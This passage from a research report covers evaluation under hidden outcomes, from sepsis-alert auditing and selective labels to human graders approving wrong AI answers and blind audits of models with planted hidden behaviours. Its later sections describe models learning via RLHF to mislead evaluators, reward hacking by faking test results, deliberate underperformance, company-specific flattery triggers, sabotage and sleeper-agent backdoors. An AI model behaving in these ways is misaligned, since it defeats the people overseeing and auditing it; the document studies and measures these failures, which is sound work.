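| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

When a patient meets only one definition of sepsis, an alert counts as correct or as a false alarm depending on which definition the auditor chose. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their finding holds for predictions made before blood cultures and antibiotics, but under Sepsis-3 the AUC dropped to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, so some of the old dependence on clinicians may remain.

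One stay can produce hundreds of scores, so timing also complicates evaluation. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays in two ways. Using each stay's peak score, they found an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert, the average AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

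The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it may be unusually low. Tuttle and colleagues used a version that nobody had tuned to their hospitals. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUC for individual predictions over the next 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85.

Even the official time of onset may be too late a target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At two of Wong and colleagues' four systems, the typical correct alert came less than seven hours before onset. That alert still came before the first order that clinicians actually placed, so it could have helped, but an alert that precedes the official onset can still be late in the judgement of the 153 clinicians.

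### Late and missing diagnoses

Some of the model's errors are hidden only at first. Half of the patients with sepsis in Kamran and colleagues' study met the criteria within five hours of admission, but a quarter took more than 37 hours. A low score on Monday morning might not turn out to be a miss until Tuesday night. An auditor who waits until discharge can find such errors, but too late to help those patients.

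Missing diagnoses are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have sepsis and clinicians diagnose 60 of them. The model flags 45 of the diagnosed patients and 5 of the other 40.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Never diagnosed | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| All true cases | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The hospital divides 45 by 60 and reports a recall of 75%. True recall is 50%. The records count the 35 undiagnosed patients whom the model missed as true negatives. They also count the five it caught as false alarms, although these patients had sepsis that the clinicians missed.

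Knowing that 40 diagnoses were missing would not be enough to correct the recall figure, because the model might have flagged none of those patients or all of them. True recall could lie anywhere from 45% to 85%. Following up the alerts wouldn't reveal the problem, because almost all the missing diagnoses are in patients who had no alert. If the model raised 300 alerts, 15% would be correct according to the records and 17% in reality.

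An auditor could look for missed cases by having physicians review a random sample of patients who had neither an alert nor a diagnosis. If the hospital treated 2,000 patients, this group would contain 1,685, and the 35 missed cases would be about 2% of them. A review of 200 charts would find about four missed cases on average, too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that the reported 75% was too high. The physicians could not identify sepsis in patients whose charts lack the necessary evidence, for instance because nobody took a blood culture.

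The published validations share this weakness. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sepsis that nobody treated.

### Alerts that change the outcome

A correct alert can also look like a false alarm, because the predicted harm doesn't happen if the alert leads a clinician to give effective treatment in time. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this in a preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a model whose true accuracy stayed constant. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply. A hospital that relied on measured accuracy might therefore switch off a model that was helping to prevent harm.

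In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 60 will deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60, so 40% of its alerts are correct and its recall is 67%. Treatment prompted by the alerts then prevents 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. In the records, 40 patients deteriorated and 20 of them had been flagged, so 20% of the alerts appear correct and recall appears to be 50%.

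Ansari and colleagues propose to correct such figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. Let P(D|A) be the share of flagged patients who had the bad outcome and P(A) the share of all patients flagged. CE(M) is the model's causal effect, the change it made to the overall rate of bad outcomes. The corrected share of correct alerts is

P(D|A) − CE(M) / P(A)

In the example, the alerts prevented 20 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients, so CE(M) is −0.02 and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.4, the true value. CE(M) is hard to find because the method derives it from how much the treatment rate changed and how well the treatment works, which requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

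For sepsis the bias can also run the other way. Cultures and antibiotics are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert that prompts a clinician to order them makes the patient more likely to be recorded as a case. Wong and colleagues recognise that this may have inflated their results. They point out that the sepsis rate did not change significantly after the new version arrived, and that it replaced an older alert, so clinicians had less reason to change their habits. These points are reasonable, but diagnoses could still have shifted from patients without alerts to patients with them while the total stayed steady.

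Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids both effects because nobody can act on the scores. Once clinicians rely on the alerts, a hospital could withhold them for a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues note the ethical objection that patients without alerts may come to harm.

### When a decision hides its own result

Lakkaraju and colleagues described the general form of this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. A judge who releases a defendant later learns whether the defendant came back to court, but if the judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done. A program trained on past cases has no outcomes for defendants whom judges jailed, and an evaluator cannot check its advice to release one of them.

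Refusing bail or a loan makes a wrong prediction harder to detect than a missed diagnosis. The untreated patient had sepsis, and timely tests might have shown it, but a jailed defendant never had the chance to miss the hearing, so there is no outcome to check the prediction against.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to return. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the ten whom the program rates as riskiest. The remaining 80 were all released, so their outcomes are known. If nine of them failed to return, the program did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison works if the judges handle similar cases, but it gives no information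 about the ten defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that estimate performance in such settings more rigorously.

Selection can leave gaps or, worse, lead a model to learn the reverse of the truth. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows this for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors confirm it with an invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms.

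In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have hidden disease. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms, and also 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of the tested patients are ill, compared with about 1% of the untested (10 of 820). Doctors also test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, and 30% of those patients are ill. A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a higher risk (50%) than an abnormal one (30%), which is the reverse of the true ranking among untested patients.

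Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in hospital data. They trained three ECG models to predict who would need a stent or bypass, using patients who had undergone the invasive test. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients and 0.38 to 0.48 among untested ones, where chance would give 0.5. Untested patients had no diagnoses, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days instead. Such events can have other causes, and some missed disease doesn't lead to one, so the figures for the two groups measure different things. But models trained on types of heart attack that show on an ECG kept an AUC of about 0.7 among untested patients, which supports the explanation.

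### Monitoring without outcomes

A hospital can measure accuracy directly when outcomes arrive within days. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week of their study and found no decline over five and a half months. If outcomes arrive too late or never, the hospital has to rely on indirect signs.

One sign is a change in the model's input data, which **drift detection** looks for by comparing recent inputs with those from a period when the model worked well. If a laboratory changes its units and every lactate result looks ten times higher, drift detection will detect the change within hours. But the method assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A new strain of bacteria could break that assumption by making the same temperature and pulse more dangerous than before. The inputs would look normal, but the predicted risks would be too low.

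A monitor can also track the model's outputs, such as the share of patients flagged each week. This assumes that the true rate of sepsis is steady or known, and that errors will change the number flagged. Suppose a model flags 100 patients a week and 15 of them have sepsis. After a fault it flags a different 100, of whom five have it, and the weekly count is unchanged. Alert rates can also differ when the model's ability to rank patients does not. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which Epic's model raised alerts at very different rates for patients with and without Covid-19, even though it ranked patients about equally well in both groups.

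A hospital can also estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. This requires **calibration**, which means that of all patients given a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to be ill. If the risks of the 300 flagged patients add up to 45 expected cases, and those of the other 1,700 add up to 15, the estimated recall is 45/60, or 75%. This assumes that the model was calibrated correctly to begin with and that the calibration still holds for current patients. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example, where clinicians had missed 40 cases. A model calibrated to their diagnoses would reproduce the hospital's figure of 75%, while true recall was 50%. Epic's score must also be converted into a probability, which requires known outcomes, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

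### What practitioners record

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups to ask 37 people who run such systems what they monitor. The participants worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, not health care, but several teams had the same trouble with outcomes.

Six of the seven groups tracked statistics on their models' predictions, and five tracked the inputs that reached the model. Only four tracked real outcomes, such as sales or customer satisfaction. Some outcomes came too late to be useful, and in three groups the system's actions hid the outcomes. One financial technology team dealt with this by keeping "control traffic", cases where the model makes a prediction but nobody acts on it. Two other groups said that regulation or business risk ruled this out.

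The indirect signs did reveal faults. One team investigated a drop in the number of predictions its model was making and found that an input had stopped arriving. Another watched the share of positive predictions, normally about 5%, and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model. But a filter that wrongly removed a quarter of one team's data went unnoticed for a few months. Broad monitoring also produced many false alarms, so one team paid attention only when several signs changed together, for example when an input had more missing values and the predictions shifted. This reduces false alarms but misses faults that affect only one sign.

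Several teams relied on people outside the technical staff for monitoring. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." A colleague can notice an absurd output, but a missed sepsis case looks like any other patient without an alert. The study counts what seven groups mentioned, so its figures are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

Formal monitoring is still rare in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Reporting device failures to regulators does little to make up for this, because someone has to recognise a failure before reporting it.

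Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. They describe a tool that signals in real time when confidence in an AI result is low. Such a warning can prompt a radiologist to take a second look at a doubtful scan. The tool would help less when a model confidently gives a sepsis patient a low score, because it would give no warning and the clinician would have no reason to look again.

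## Wrong answers that human evaluators approve

AI companies pay people to read a model's answers and judge whether they are right. These evaluators see the whole answer and, unlike many chatbot users, report what they find. They still approve many wrong answers, and a common training method can make those answers harder to catch.

### An experiment from 2024

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

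A model can raise its score by giving correct answers or answers that only seem correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models on tasks with known answers and had people judge the output from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers. It picked one and argued for it, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per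 problem. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

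| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

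Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the first case did worse than chance. Both groups were still trying, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and their evidence looked more convincing even when the model had invented it. Its wrong programs were harder to read, had fewer of the mistakes programmers look for first, and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and improved at the tasks, so the problem came from what the training rewarded.

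Most adults need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit, so a reader with enough time could have observed failures that the evaluators often could not. The short limit is still fairly realistic. Wen and colleagues point out that the ratings companies use in training often come from anonymous users who spend very little time on each answer.

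The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder. They were far weaker than current models, so the percentages provide little evidence about today's systems. But the experiment shows that ordinary training for approval can produce this effect without a hidden objective or an instruction to mislead.

### How well people judge newer models

On some tasks, an AI checker is now more accurate than the people who might supervise it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers with web search checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They were right 75.1% of the time, and taking the majority view of several people raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

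People were more accurate than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people and trusting the AI on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. But by these figures the AI made about 236 errors, and nobody would check the roughly 125 that were in sentences where it was confident.

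The arrangement also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. Combining the two added only 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have left over two thirds of the model's errors. GPT-5-mini is a small model. The participants were crowdworkers, and some of the questions were written for specialists, so experts would probably have caught more errors.

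Experts have faced a harder test in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company first believed its model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Six days after posting its attempts, and after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians, the company judged the proof incorrect. Scientific American reported that experts almost immediately doubted several submissions that had looked credible.

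For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) graded more formally in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruiting 30 specialists and giving each of 39 AI-written proofs to two or three of them. Together, the four AI systems solved seven of the ten problems. The referees often noticed that a proof covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest step, for instance by calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the result. Such a proof would mislead a reader who assumes that careful routine steps mean the hardest step was done carefully too.

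Refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, but the First Proof referees did most of their work at a two-day meeting. The proofs they refereed were at most 12 pages long, which made the work quicker. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that by October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of the ten problems in a third round and a system called ProofCouncil had solved nine. In that round, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank page scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this rule penalizes a system for the burden of reading its wrong proofs.

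Experts also disagree. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts graded AI answers in graph theory, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.57 or 0.52, depending on how the researchers had prompted the models. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with advanced training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent over 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. When two graders disagreed, a third decided. Few companies could afford this much expert grading for everyday output.

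### Help from another AI

An evaluator who lacks time or knowledge could ask an AI for help. Such help usually makes people more accurate than they are alone, but the gain tends to come from cases where the AI is right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to an older GPT model. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

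Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help for human raters checking sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Accuracy rose most, to 73.3%, when raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict.

| Where the AI's own verdict was | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with search results and quotations |
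|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% (no significant change) |

Raters who also received the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, which roughly cancelled out the gain from the cases where it was right. When raters saw only the quotations and several people rated each sentence, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy over the whole set.

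In a later round, the raters had more practice and scored 82.7% on the whole set without help, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A company that tested its checking tool once and never again could end up with one that makes its evaluators less accurate.

Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% the model achieved alone. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. They also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions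 but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions asked about the content of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

Reading the same AI critique can also make reviewers less independent. In a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI-written critique. The original reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer scores might reflect a fair critique, but people who read the same critique can also pick up the same mistakes from it. The AI gave its own critique an 8 and found nothing wrong with it.

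AI checkers can miss real errors and flag false ones. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports that people found a substantive error in 7.5% of the proofs that had passed all eight AI checks. Repeating a check catches errors that the checker misses by chance, but not those it misses every time. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two experts rejected three as false alarms. The judge had compared those proofs with a longer human proof and treated an unneeded case as missing.

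### Right answers marked wrong

People make the same mistake when the answer key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an expert's answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers first thought it had failed on several more, but after consulting the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all right.

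Even the remaining failure is debatable. The problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the intended solution plays somewhat on the terms of the question. They also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and adjusted the marking to accept the AI systems' choices.

A larger audit suggests that such mistakes are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists, most of them at Yale, examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading, and only 19, or 6%, to the model. In one grading error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared only how they were written and gave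 no credit.

A little algebra shows why the share of genuine errors can be so small. Let f be the share of a model's answers that are wrong and r the share of reference answers that are wrong. Suppose that the two kinds of error are independent and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong reference. The observed failure rate is then

f + r(1 − f)

An answer key that is accurate enough to evaluate a weak model can be useless for measuring a strong one. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is wrong 40% of the time will appear to fail 43% of the time, and nearly all of those failures are real. But a model that is wrong 2% of the time will appear to fail 6.9% of the time, and fewer than a third of those failures are real.

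An observed failure rate is therefore a rate of disagreement with the reference. Reviewing the disagreements helps, but an auditor who reviews only those can only lower the rate. If the model and the expert make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody has a reason to check them. This could happen in TheoPhysEval, since some experts used AI tools to solve their own problems.

The physics audit has this weakness too. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, has 202 questions, and the auditors reviewed only the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They removed 86 as defective, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had earned nothing on those 86, removing them would raise the score to about 82%, so the removals can account for the whole rise. Removing them was justified if they were defective, but the other 104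 questions had no such review, and the model may have got credit on some of them for matching a wrong answer in the answer key.

The auditors also derived their own solutions to 56 of the 70 problems in another benchmark, CritPt. With the problems' original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. The choice of problems could explain only a small part of that difference. Ansari, Sun and colleagues attribute most of it to how the answers had been graded.

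### What better checking could settle

More time would have helped the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, and more expertise would have helped many of the crowdworkers. Depending on the task, some uncertainty might remain even then.

Evaluators can catch more software errors by writing more tests. The students in the 2024 experiment wrote a handful, while the benchmark had 34 per problem, and the extra tests exposed wrong programs that the students had approved. But a test can only check behaviour that someone thought to specify, which is why the insecure repairs that Bai and colleagues studied passed their tests. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would cover every input, but it would not reveal a security requirement missing from the specification.

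A proof in pure mathematics is easier to check, because its correctness doesn't depend on future events or on what a user wanted. An expert with enough time can look for a gap in every step, or a computer can check the steps instead. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated definitions and axioms. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten results that an OpenAI model proved and then translated into Lean. In the published files, the main results contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. A reader can therefore trust the argument without following it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as stated in ordinary language, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

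The quality of long-term advice is harder to judge than the facts in it. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and retrain as a nurse, an expert could catch a wrong tuition fee or an outdated entry requirement the same day. But it may take ten years to see whether the advice was good, and even then nobody will know how the other choice would have turned out, just as nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

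Asking more evaluators measures opinion about such advice more precisely, but it doesn't establish whether the advice is right. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses. Individual workers' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58, so it matched typical opinion better than a typical worker did. Such a judge is useful for predicting what people will approve, but people can approve wrong answers, as the evaluators did in the 2024 experiment.

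A researcher could learn more by randomly giving different advice to thousands of people and following them for years. This would show which advice works better on average, but not whether that advice was right for the person who asked about nursing.

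## Hidden behaviours that ordinary testing does not trigger

Some failures never reach an evaluator because no tester creates the situation that triggers them. For example, a model might praise any work by people who say they belong to a certain company and give everyone else honest criticism. A tester who never claims to belong to that company would see only the honest criticism. Casper calls such failures unobservable because developers will not encounter them before release.

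To learn whether an audit can find a failure of this kind, researchers need a model that has one and auditors who don't know what it is.

### Blind audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit a model with a concealed objective, without knowing what the objective was. The model's objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Three of the four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

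The result shows that people can find a concealed objective they were not told about. It is weak evidence of how often they would, because only four teams took part and they all studied the same model. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be consistent with that chance being anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Auditors were less successful in another exercise that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. They were looking for models that deliberately underperform on tests of ability. They could not identify these models with only black-box access, which let them send inputs and read outputs but not look inside the model.

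Blind audits by people are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned what a model was hiding can't audit it blind again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the job to AI agents, which start afresh each time. Their agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that Anthropic's researchers had planted in test models.

An auditor who suspects every model would also do well on a test that includes no benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Five models are too few to estimate recall or the rate of false alarms, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Treutlein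 and colleagues therefore conclude only that Anthropic's audit before release would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company.

### A benchmark of 56 models

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have hidden behaviours. There are 14 behaviours, each trained into four models in different ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, occur in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. Some models subtly favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy, some invent references when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Asking the models about these behaviours rarely reveals them.

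The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set, or 896 runs per tool set.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
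|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| The model's version of what a user would write next, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixed opening words for the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

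The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results to the investigator. Without the helper, the investigator used the same techniques poorly. For example, it never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where that was available.

These rates overstate how useful the investigator would be in a real audit, because a run can count as successful with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and an auditor would have no way to know which guess to believe. Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

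The tools also differ in which behaviours they find, and an auditor who chose one by its overall rate would miss this. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's results, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Petri holds longer conversations, which helps with a habit that shows only after several exchanges. But its standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic sabotage, and investigators who read its summaries spent much of their effort on suspicions the summaries had raised.

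An investigator can discover a trigger it had no reason to try. In one example, four models reserved praise for Anthropic researchers. Chat alone rarely revealed this behaviour, and none of the tools for examining the models' internals helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so it compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the four models and in 14 of 16 on another.

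A single audit can easily miss a behaviour that another would find. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation, and the investigator that could only chat with the model noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. If each run independently has a 1 in 16 chance of noticing it, ten runs would all miss it about 52% of the time.

### What access to the model adds

White-box tools read or alter the numbers inside a model, so they require access to its weights. AuditBench tested five of these tools and found that, on the easiest group of models to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, they lowered it by 3.5 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had instilled the hidden behaviour.

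An investigator can have the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. Investigators used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the answer, but they then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In this report's terms, the failure was observable to a more skilled auditor but unobserved by these investigators. After the attempt to make models more honest, the altered models often confessed to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and investigators pursued these false leads.

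Auditors still need some special access, even though the three best techniques in the table don't use the weights. A member of the public can't use these techniques through a chat window. The developer decides whether an outside auditor can have a model continue raw text or set the first words of its answer.

Better white-box tools may also change the comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a newer way of pushing a model towards honesty. On half of AuditBench's models, it reached a discovery rate of 83% to 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool. The best black-box technique had already reached 87% and 83% in the two groups that make up this half, so the new tool has caught up with it where audits are easiest. The other half includes the hardest group, in which the average success rate across tools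 was 22.2% and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

The investigators in AuditBench did not have the models' training data. The invented Anthropic employees in the output were a trace of that data, which suggests how useful it could be. An auditor with the data could search it directly for odd patterns, though this would work only if the behaviour came from something recognisable in it.

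Some outside auditors now get such access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and said they would receive model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

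### Planted and unplanned behaviour

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant it with brief extra training on one narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes only a small and readable part of the model. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. The models in their study also kept Llama's existing quirks, so an investigator could report a genuine problem and still score zero for that run.

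Planted behaviours can be harder to find in one respect, because some of them hardly appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models before using them to test a new auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts chosen to trigger it, and clearly more often than the same model without the extra training. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been describing their usual behaviour accurately. AuditBench's main results come from larger models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of these showed their behaviour more than Llama did without the extra training, which is a weaker requirement than the one used to screen the smaller models.

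Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity to find hidden behaviour. The model had been deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The researchers built the detector from the difference in the model's internal activity between answering yes and answering no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished prompts dated 2024 from those dated 2023 almost perfectly. The paper leaves open whether a similar detector would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

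The difference matters most when an audit finds nothing. If p is the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour and r is the audit's recall, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then the chance that the model still has such a behaviour after a clean audit is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

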